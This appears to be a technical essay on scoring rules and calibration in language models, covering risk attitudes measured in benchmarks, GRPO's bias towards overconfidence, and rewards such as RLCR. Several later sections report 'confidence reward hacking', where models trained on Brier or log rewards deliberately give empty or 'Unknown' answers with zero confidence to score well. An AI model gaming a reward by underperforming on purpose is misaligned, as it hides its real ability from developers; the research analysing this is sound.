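If she is risk-averse, her report changes because the score can act as insurance. Suppose, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, that she has 10 in savings and a flood would destroy 5. She has square-root utility and receives the Brier payment on top of her savings. In the formula for her reported odds, u′(S₁)/u′(S₀) becomes u′(5 + S₁)/u′(10 + S₀). Extra money is worth more to her after a flood, so she raises her report to earn a larger payment in that case. With a belief of 20%, she reports about 26%. If the flood didn't threaten her savings, she would report 20.4%.

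The binarized rule doesn't solve this problem. She still receives either the prize or nothing, but the prize is now worth more to her after a flood. Let D₁ be the utility that the prize adds if the flood happens and D₀ the utility that it adds if it doesn't. Her best report then satisfies

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × D₁/D₀.

With a prize of 1, the homeowner again reports about 26%.

A person's choices depend on probability multiplied by utility. If both the probability of an event and the value of money when it happens are unknown, no set of choices can separate them. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler set out this problem in a 1988 article on separating probability elicitation from utilities. Suppose someone is indifferent between buying and selling, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a flood. She may give the flood a 50% chance and value money equally whether or not it floods. Or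 she may give it a 20% chance and value money four times as much after a flood, since 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. Either way, she would make the same choices in any bet on the flood, so further bets can't show which is true.

An outside market can completely hide a forecaster's belief. Suppose a risk-averse forecaster can freely trade tickets that pay $1 if there is a flood, at 30 cents each. If she thinks the chance of a flood is higher than 30%, she buys tickets. Each purchase lowers the value to her of an extra dollar after a flood, relative to an extra dollar without one, and she stops when another ticket is no longer worth 30 cents. At that point, her believed odds of a flood multiplied by this relative value equal the odds implied by the price. A small scoring payment offers her the same trade-off, so her best report is about 30%, whatever she believes.

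If we define an AI system's belief as the probability that best accounts for its choices, that probability is unique only given an assumption about how much the system values the payoffs in each outcome. The assumption is fairly safe for the colour of an urn. It is less safe for whether a company will retire the system, or for an event that the system's training has taught it to treat as terrible. In those cases, a researcher needs evidence other than the system's choices about that event to separate what it expects from what it cares about.

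### Measured risk attitudes of language models

The size of the distortion from risk depends on the curvature of the language model's utility function, if the model has one. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated models' risk attitudes by asking them to choose between a gamble and a sure amount. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens of imaginary money or nothing with equal probability, and the sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens in whole steps. The researchers asked each question 50 times and estimated the model's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount at which it would choose each option half the time.

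A risk-neutral chooser should be indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10 tokens. The models closest to neutrality gamble when the sure amount is 9 and take the sure amount when it is 10, which puts their estimated switching point halfway between. A result near 9.5 is therefore consistent with neutrality, but the scale is too coarse to distinguish neutrality from very slight risk aversion.

Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among the smaller models, with GPT-5.4 nano at 7.06, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of risk neutrality.

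Square-root utility implies a certainty equivalent of 5 tokens for this gamble, so all of these models are less risk-averse than the forecaster in the table. If GPT-4.1's utility were a power of the payoff, and the model treated Brier payments in the same way as tokens, its figure implies that it would report a belief of 0.8 as about 0.76. A risk-neutral GPT-5.6 would report 0.8.

Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the trend to a change in how models decide. Older models usually calculated the expected value correctly but let details of the scenario override it, while newer ones calculate it and choose accordingly. Among the answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model may be risk-neutral, then, because it treats the question as an arithmetic problem. If it treated a scoring rule the same way, that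 would be enough for an honest report.

Neutrality over 20 tokens doesn't guarantee neutrality over larger sums. In another test, the gamble paid half or one and a half times an average that ranged from $10 to $10 million. Four frontier models became more cautious as the amounts grew:

| Model | Discount for risk at $10 | Discount for risk at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
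| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

The discount is the share of the gamble's average value that the model would give up for certainty. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. Logarithmic utility implies a discount of 13% on this gamble. A forecaster with logarithmic utility and no money besides the Brier payment would report about 0.7 when they believed the probability was 0.8.

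The researchers also told models that their final number of tokens would determine, for example, how many extra processors they would receive or how much money a person would get. Of the 42 comparisons that produced usable estimates, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of these consequences. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only when the tokens became money for a person, and its certainty equivalent then fell by 0.67 tokens. Even with no consequence attached, Moonshot's Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens for itself but only 7.76 on behalf of a person.

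Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the clearest exception to the trend towards neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues found it strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, most of all when the gamble concerned its own autonomy or influence. It often wrote that the gamble had the higher expected value, then declined it for other reasons. In one case, it wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. If that is true, the number of decisions it may make alone doesn't measure its payoff, so its refusal doesn't reveal its attitude to risk.

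Opus 5 was also the least consistent of the four frontier models in the stability tests. The benchmark's "stability" figures measure spread, so a higher number means less stability, although one passage calls Opus 5 the more stable model. The spread across repeated answers was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and below 0.04 for the other three. Offering all the sure amounts in one conversation instead of separately moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens and left those of the other three unchanged.

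The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did, so its refusals are weak evidence about its attitude to risk.

Other experiments found more risk aversion. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and variability. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. They had to answer with a single token and no reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they reasoned first. Even the most neutral models in the benchmark became cautious when choosing a fund for teachers' pensions. Buchanan and Foster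 also trained an open model to adopt a chosen degree of risk aversion, so a developer could in principle make a forecaster risk-neutral before asking it for bets.

Correcting the reports of an existing model is harder, because it may not have one stable utility function to put into the formula. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices of six small open models. The best one predicted 94% of new choices by an instruction-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those by a reasoning model of the same size. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different position, or adding a clearly inferior third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

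All of this evidence concerns stated payoffs. Training that maximises average reward is risk-neutral about the score, although some algorithms can introduce biases.

A researcher could directly measure the distortion in a finished model's reports by adding events of known probability to the same prompt, with the same payoffs. Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed this kind of correction for people in 2009. If a model reports 76% for an urn with an 80% chance of red, its other reports of 76% may also reflect beliefs of 80%. But a model may copy the 80% from the prompt, and the test would then show no distortion even if the payoffs were affecting its other forecasts.

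## Training a model on a scoring rule

When a scoring rule supplies a training reward, the model does not need to desire a high score or have an attitude to risk, because the training program uses the score to adjust the model. How it does this depends on the form of the forecast.

If a network outputs its probability directly as a number, the program can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the score, and shift every weight in the direction that raises it. A language model usually writes its forecast as text, after some reasoning, and the program can't differentiate through a choice of words. It can use a policy gradient instead ("policy" means the model's way of choosing its responses at random):

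1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. The program scores each forecast against the outcome.
3. It subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It makes responses with positive differences more likely and those with negative differences less likely, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing, and the model's four answers are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the bill passes, 90% gets the best Brier score, and the update makes the model more confident. If the bill fails, the update favours 60%. Over many such bills, each answer's average advantage over the mean score of the four is 0.005 for 60%, 0.015 for 70%, 0.005 for 80% and −0.025 for 90%, so the updates gradually concentrate the model's answers on 70%. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) points out that where a program can apply a proper score directly,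 it reaches the same optimum without the randomness of a policy gradient.

### What the best policy reports

The program is trained on whether each bill passed or failed, and is never given the 70% figure. Suppose half of all bills have the government's backing, and 90% of those pass, compared with 50% of the rest. If the input doesn't indicate which bills have backing, the network's best report is 70% for every bill. If the network can tell which ones do, its best reports are 90% for those bills and 50% for the rest, and its average Brier score rises from −0.21 to −0.17.

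More generally, group the training cases into classes that the network can't tell apart. Let f be the frequency of the event within a class and q the network's report for that class. By the same algebra as for a single forecaster,

average score = −average of (q − f)² − average of f(1 − f).

The best policy therefore reports q = f in every class. A network can also raise its score by learning to distinguish more classes, which reduces the second term. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this for models that search the news before forecasting. It split a model's shortfall into an information gap, caused by evidence the model didn't find, and a reporting gap, caused by failing to report the probability that its evidence supports.

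This is weaker than showing that the model reports its belief, partly because f is a frequency in the training data. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a model to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly change the activity of a group of others. Strong effects are rare for most of these groups, but the researchers' dataset had equal numbers of strong effects and non-effects. If the input holds no useful clue, the best report on that dataset is 50%. A model that believed strong effects were rare and reported a low probability would score badly, and training would push its reports away from its belief.

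The reward also applies only to the report, so nothing in this training makes the model use the 70% estimate when it later drafts a budget that depends on the bill. In practice, training can also stop before it reaches the best policy, because the expected score changes little near it.

### Pretraining as log scoring

Language models are already trained on a scoring rule before anyone asks them for a forecast. During pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its score is the log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The log score is also strictly proper when there are many outcomes, so the best policy is to give each token a probability equal to how often it comes next in contexts the network can't tell apart.

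*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an argument for why training on the log score leads to calibration. Take all the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose the model gives them 80% of its probability in total, but they make up only 70% of the actual text. Scaling their probabilities down, and the others up, would improve the log score. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will therefore tend to close the gap during training. The argument covers a single threshold, so it doesn't guarantee calibration at every level of confidence.

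These probabilities are about text, so a model that gives 70% to "Yes" after a question about a bill has estimated how often such a passage continues with "Yes", and the people who write about bills may be wrong. Still, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models with only this training, known as base models, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were also calibrated over the meanings of their answers. But they became poorly calibrated when they reasoned before answering mathematics questions.

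### How later training loses calibration

Developers then train base models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Calibration charts that OpenAI published when it introduced GPT-4 in 2023 show that the model was better calibrated before reinforcement learning than after. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral 7B to find which step worsens calibration. The base version and one that had learned to imitate example answers were both trained with log scoring. They were better calibrated than the third, which had also learned from comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, a method that doesn't use a proper score.

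Rewarding correct answers has a similar effect. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability q and "No" otherwise, and gets one point for a correct answer. Its average reward is q if the bill passes and 1 − q if it fails. This is the improper rule that scores a forecaster by the probability she assigned to the actual outcome, so the training pushes the token probabilities towards certainty, whatever the evidence. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* how reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's answers on a single dominant one. Most benchmarks add to the problem by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score.

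The chat format may account for part of the loss. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work tested instruction-trained models only in that format, so that work couldn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the format. These models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as a user's.

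### When the algorithm changes the rule

Restoring a proper score as the reward doesn't guarantee calibration, because the training algorithm may alter the reward. Policy-gradient training maximises the average reward and ignores its spread, as a risk-neutral forecaster would, but only if the gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that the average update follows the gradient of the average reward. Subtracting the group's average reward preserves the direction of the average update and only shrinks it by a constant factor.

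Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics, breaks the condition because, after subtracting the average, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This does little harm for questions with a fixed right answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups the division makes the algorithm maximise 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the model's probability of success. Both increase with p, so always giving the right answer is still best.

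For events that could go either way, the division changes which report is best. Take a bill with a 70% chance of passing and a group of just two reports, 70% and 80%. If the bill passes, their Brier scores are −0.09 and −0.04, so the 80% report is 0.025 above the group's average. If the bill fails, the scores are −0.49 and −0.64, and the 80% report is 0.075 below it. On average the 80% report loses:

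0.7 × 0.025 − 0.3 × 0.075 = −0.005.

But the standard deviation of the two scores is 0.025 if the bill passes and 0.075 if it fails. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the gain into 1 and the loss into −1, so the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, and the update now favours the 80% report. Under the Brier score, the overconfident report lost three times as much if the bill failed as it gained if the bill passed, and the division removed that difference.

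In larger groups, let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the scores if the event happens and σ₀ its value if it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec showed that GRPO weights the two outcomes by roughly 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀. If the event's true probability is p, training therefore pulls the reports towards a value q with

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁.

The formula has the same form as the one for a forecaster who values money differently in the two outcomes. When the reports cluster closely around a value m, σ₀/σ₁ is about m/(1 − m) for any smooth, strictly proper rule. So if a model's reports cluster at the correct 70%, GRPO pulls them towards about 84%. The target rises with the reports, so they keep rising until they reach the highest probability the model can state. For an event with a chance below one half, the reports fall to the lowest probability it can state.

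Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" outcomes. A minimal model picked one of 99 probabilities for each category and received the log score. GRPO drove its reports to 1% or 99%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24. Without the division by the spread, the error was 0.002. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the spread either, had errors of 0.005 and 0.002. Accuracy was 75% in every case when a report above 50% counted as a prediction that the event would happen, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

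On the gene task, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, and tested it on genes whose suppression it had not seen in training. The ECE was 0.29 with GRPO and about 0.04 with each of the alternatives, again with almost no difference in accuracy. The GRPO figure is from the end of training. Its validation score had begun to fall early on, so a developer who stopped training then would probably have seen a smaller error.

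Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes, where the division can also flatten the reports or shift probability from one outcome to another. In their forecasting experiments, it made the reports too extreme, whether the reward was the Brier or the log score.

### Training on resolved forecasts

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on past events, provided the model sees only news from before the forecast date. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a candidate would win Portugal's presidential runoff. Five runs used the same data and settings, without GRPO's division, but different strictly proper rules. These were the scores on 965 other questions:

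| Training reward | Average Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | −0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | −0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | −0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.173 | 0.095 |

The spherical score is another standard proper scoring rule. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low ticket prices, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight on prices near 50 cents. For comparison, a constant forecast of 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would score −0.204.

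An honest, risk-neutral forecaster would give the same reports under all five rules, but the models trained on them gave different forecasts. Beta(8,8) has over a thousand times less weight at 10 cents than at 50, so it gives little reward for distinguishing unlikely events from very unlikely ones. That may explain why the model trained on it was poorly calibrated, since most of the events didn't happen. The ranking of the other rules is less certain. Turtel and colleagues trained a model only once on most of them, and when they repeated the log and Brier runs, the small differences in overall performance varied from run to run.

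Ye and colleagues also trained the model to find its own evidence. They used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, and 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, most of them forecast on several dates. All of these events came after the model's release, which matters because, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns, resolved questions may already be in a model's pretraining data. On later events, the model's Brier score improved from −0.731 to −0.626 and its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. (This version of the Brier score adds up the errors for every outcome, so the figures aren't comparable with the table.) The crowd forecast was still better, by an average of 0.40 in log score.

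To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles. The trained model scored about 0.06 better. Giving four different readers the articles the trained model had found, instead of the original model's, improved their scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and some of it appeared even without articles. The scores are consistent with the model having learned either to state what the evidence already led it to expect or to weigh evidence in a new way.

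### Training confidence in a given answer

A scoring rule can also be applied to the model's confidence that its own answer is right. The simplest approach is to fix the answer first, so that the reward affects only the confidence (rewarding both together creates other incentives). In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The reward was the log score, with the confidence expressed as a fraction q.

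Full confidence in a wrong answer would score minus infinity, so the researchers clipped q to keep it slightly away from 0 and 1. All reports beyond a given limit earn the same reward, but clipping doesn't change the incentive between the limits.

The ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, rose from 59% to 86%. The researchers also trained a separate classifier to use the model's internal activity to recognise right answers. It was about as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.019, and ranked right answers above wrong ones 82% of the time. Much of the information about which answers were right was therefore available inside the network without the confidence training, but the original model's stated confidence reflected little of it. The classifier also learned from answers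 marked right or wrong, however, so its success doesn't show that the model used this information in its choices.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoided sampling confidence figures altogether. Their program reads off the probability qᵢ that the model would write each whole percentage i from 0 to 100, and computes the average penalty

sum of qᵢ × (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program can differentiate this expression directly. If answers of a given kind are right with frequency f, the expected penalty is f(1 − f) plus the average of (f − i/100)², weighted by qᵢ. The best policy therefore always writes the percentage closest to f. If f is two thirds, it writes 67% every time and gives no probability to 66% or 68%, so the spread of its token probabilities conveys no doubt about the figure.

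The method needed only 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors, but the results depended heavily on the model. On the type of question used in training, the ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B, it fell only from 0.631 to 0.421, although the loss has the same optimum for all three.

Li, Wu and colleagues also trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A calibrated estimate of how reliable a model's answers are can therefore come from a different model, so it need not express the answering model's belief.

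### Calibration on new kinds of question

The frequency result applies to cases like those in the training data. On other questions, calibration depends on what the network happens to generalise. Both methods can be tested on this, since their developers trained on one set of questions and measured ECE on others:

| Method | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B | Trivia (as in training) | 0.346 | 0.023 |
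| | Medical exams | 0.448 | 0.115 |
| | Common sense | 0.282 | 0.293 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | Multi-step factual (as in training) | 0.480 | 0.041 |
| | Trivia | 0.190 | 0.039 |
| | School mathematics | 0.190 | 0.128 |
| | Implicit reasoning | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| | Common misconceptions | 0.377 | 0.196 |

ConfTuner's improvement carried over almost completely from one kind of factual question to another. On other kinds of question, the remaining error was three to thirteen times as large as on the training questions. On common-sense questions, Rewarding Doubt didn't reduce the ECE, but the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 54% to 64%. A model can evidently learn to recognise its better answers without learning how confident to be overall on a new subject.

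Calibration also carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues trained the Llama model only on percentages, but it also became better at choosing between "high", "medium" and "low". They then asked the trained model to express uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o convert phrases such as "fairly certain" into percentages. The average ECE was 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the original model's phrases and 0.108 for the trained model's percentages. The training had therefore changed more than a habit of writing particular numbers, although phrases, like percentages, are still reports.

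## Rewarding an answer and its stated confidence together

When a scoring rule rewards only the stated confidence, the answer has to stay fixed. A developer may want to train both at once, so that the model learns to solve more problems and to state how likely each solution is to be right. But the model then chooses the answer as well as the probability, so unlike a weather forecaster, it controls the event it is forecasting and can easily make sure that its answer is wrong.

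Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and reports 70%, its expected Brier score is −0.7 × 0.3, or −0.21. If it writes nonsense and reports 0%, it scores 0, the highest score possible. Under the log score, the best answer has an expected score of −0.61, and the nonsense again scores 0. Both scores are still proper, because the true probability is the best report for whatever answer the model gives, and the report of 0% is honest. But the expected score is highest when that probability is 0 or 1, and a model can always make it 0 by writing nonsense.

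Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They took a model that answered 63% of a set of factual questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration became perfect and its accuracy fell to zero. Applying the updates only to the text after the answer kept accuracy at 62% and reduced the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.08, but this method can't teach the model to answer better.

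### Adding a point for a right answer

The reward that Damani and colleagues propose, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds one point for a right answer to the Brier score. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. Then

reward = c − (q − c)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

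p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is the usual Brier penalty for a misreport, so the best report for any given answer is the true probability. With that report, the expected reward is p², which increases with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance.

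The Brier score equals the profit from a bundle of small bets, with two tickets on the event bought at every price below the report, minus 1 if the event happens. That deduction is the same whatever the report, so a forecaster who can't affect the event can ignore it. But when the event is that the model's own answer is right, the deduction gives the model a reason to answer wrongly. RLCR's extra point for a right answer exactly cancels the deduction.

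RLCR gives a model little reason to attempt hard questions. Giving an answer with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 if the reward is one point for a right answer.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. In both runs, they omitted the step in GRPO that divides by the spread of rewards and makes the trained model overconfident.

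| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other subjects | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (original model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
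| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the subjects used in training, RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA nearly always stated a confidence above 90%, and it was no more likely to give the higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one. The model trained with RLCR gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time.

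Most of the improvement came from the reward. RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis still had an error of 0.09.

On other subjects, the remaining error was large. Good average calibration can also be a coincidence. On a common-sense test where every version of the model was right about 90% of the time, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%.

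The researchers also tested coherence by sampling several answers to each question and adding up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The total should be at most 1, since only one answer can be right. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On other subjects they exceeded 1, but by less than the correctness-only model's totals did. Weighting each sampled answer by its confidence also gave better results than a simple majority vote. The stated confidences therefore contain useful information, but a program did the weighting, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself would act on them.

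In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retrained RLCR to compare it with their own method and found larger losses of accuracy. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with a reward for correctness alone. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. The benchmarks included difficult competition problems, where RLCR gives a model the least incentive to try, and this may partly explain the larger losses.

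### When giving up pays

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use the term "confidence reward hacking" for answering wrongly on purpose in order to be well calibrated. They worked out which rewards rule it out. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, honest confidence and the likeliest answer are both optimal (though other choices may do equally well) if and only if:

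- at every q, a small increase in the report changes the two rewards in the ratio of a fair bet at price q, so that f′(q)/(1 − q) = −g′(q)/q;
- f never falls as q rises;
- f(0) is at least as large as g(0), so that a right answer stated with no confidence earns no less than a wrong one.

The last condition is enough to protect accuracy. An honest model's expected reward is qf(q) + (1 − q)g(q). As q rises, this changes at the rate f(q) − g(q), because the fair-bet condition makes the other terms cancel. Since f never falls and g never rises, this rate is lowest at q = 0. If it isn't negative there, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

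RLCR only just passes, since f(0) and g(0) are both 0. If a developer gives the Brier score a weight of k, then f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is still 0, so the reward passes only if k is at most 1. An honest attempt has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of being right. With k above 1, this is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k, and the model does better by giving up, which earns 0. With k = 2, that happens whenever p is below 50%. If the reward is instead a point for correctness plus the log score, giving up is better whenever p is below about 65%.

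| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries are expected rewards for an honest report. A large enough bonus for correctness can protect accuracy under any bounded scoring rule, but no finite bonus works for the log score, which has no lower limit. A developer can fix this by limiting how low stated confidence can go. Tan and colleagues multiplied the log score by about 0.19 in one of their rewards. This reward meets the conditions above a confidence of 1/202, and their models couldn't state a lower one.

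Damani and colleagues had already produced the problem in an artificial task. The model saw at most five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. When trained on correctness plus the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, whereas with RLCR it predicted correctly 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score still reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of giving up on correct answers.

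Tan and colleagues found the behaviour on standard datasets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller relative of the model in the RLCR experiments, on mathematics problems from DeepMath and on HotpotQA. They also used a version of HotpotQA with two randomly chosen sources removed from each question. Questions missing relevant sources were harder because the model had to rely on knowledge from its training.

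| Reward | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 53.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
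| Correctness + log | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy with the doubled Brier score fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern for a model that gives up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. Tan and colleagues warn that a developer could miss this if overall accuracy rose during training.

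On DeepMath, the collapse went further than the thresholds alone would explain. A model that can learn to solve 53% of the easy problems must have a better than even chance on many of them, so the doubled Brier score should have rewarded it for answering those. It collapsed anyway, possibly because its chances were lower early in training, when giving up scored better than answering on most problems. Once a model stops trying, it produces no right answers to learn from.

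An incentive to give up doesn't always have this effect. Another small model, Qwen 3 4B, kept its accuracy on DeepMath under both hackable rewards that include a point for correctness. Google's Gemma 4 E2B kept its accuracy on the modified HotpotQA under correctness plus the log score, but lost accuracy under the doubled Brier score. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model finds the loophole.

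A model that gives up typically writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The grader marks "Unknown" as wrong, so the confidence is accurate, and a developer who checked only calibration would not see a problem. But the confidence reveals only the model's belief about the answer it gave, not how likely its best guess would have been to be right.

Even RLCR does little to discourage abstaining on hard questions. On the hardest part of the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 3 4B abstained 25% of the time after RLCR training, about as often as before training, compared with 6% after training for correctness alone. This fits the formula, since p² changes little when p is small.

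### How the reward's shape tilts confidence

Many rewards satisfy the conditions and have the same best report, but they penalise misstated confidence differently. For a stated confidence q, the reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, reporting 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while reporting 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04. A reward named Overconfidence-1000 penalises underconfidence more, with a loss of 0.004 for reporting 90% and 0.006 for reporting 50%.

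Since training stops short of the optimum, these differences can affect the reports. Tan and colleagues found that the models' errors tended to follow the penalties. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, followed by those trained with Overconfidence-1000. RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models on a large set of mathematics problems. The trend was similar across datasets and models, except for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

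Severe penalties for overconfidence can also reduce accuracy, even when answering wrongly would not increase the reward. On the easy DeepMath problems, Qwen 2.5 3B reached 33% accuracy with the hybrid and 51% with RLCR. Tan and colleagues suggest that such a reward initially favours responses with low stated confidence. Since these are less often right, the model has fewer successes to learn from. The hybrid also gives only about half as much reward as RLCR for answers with a small chance of being right.

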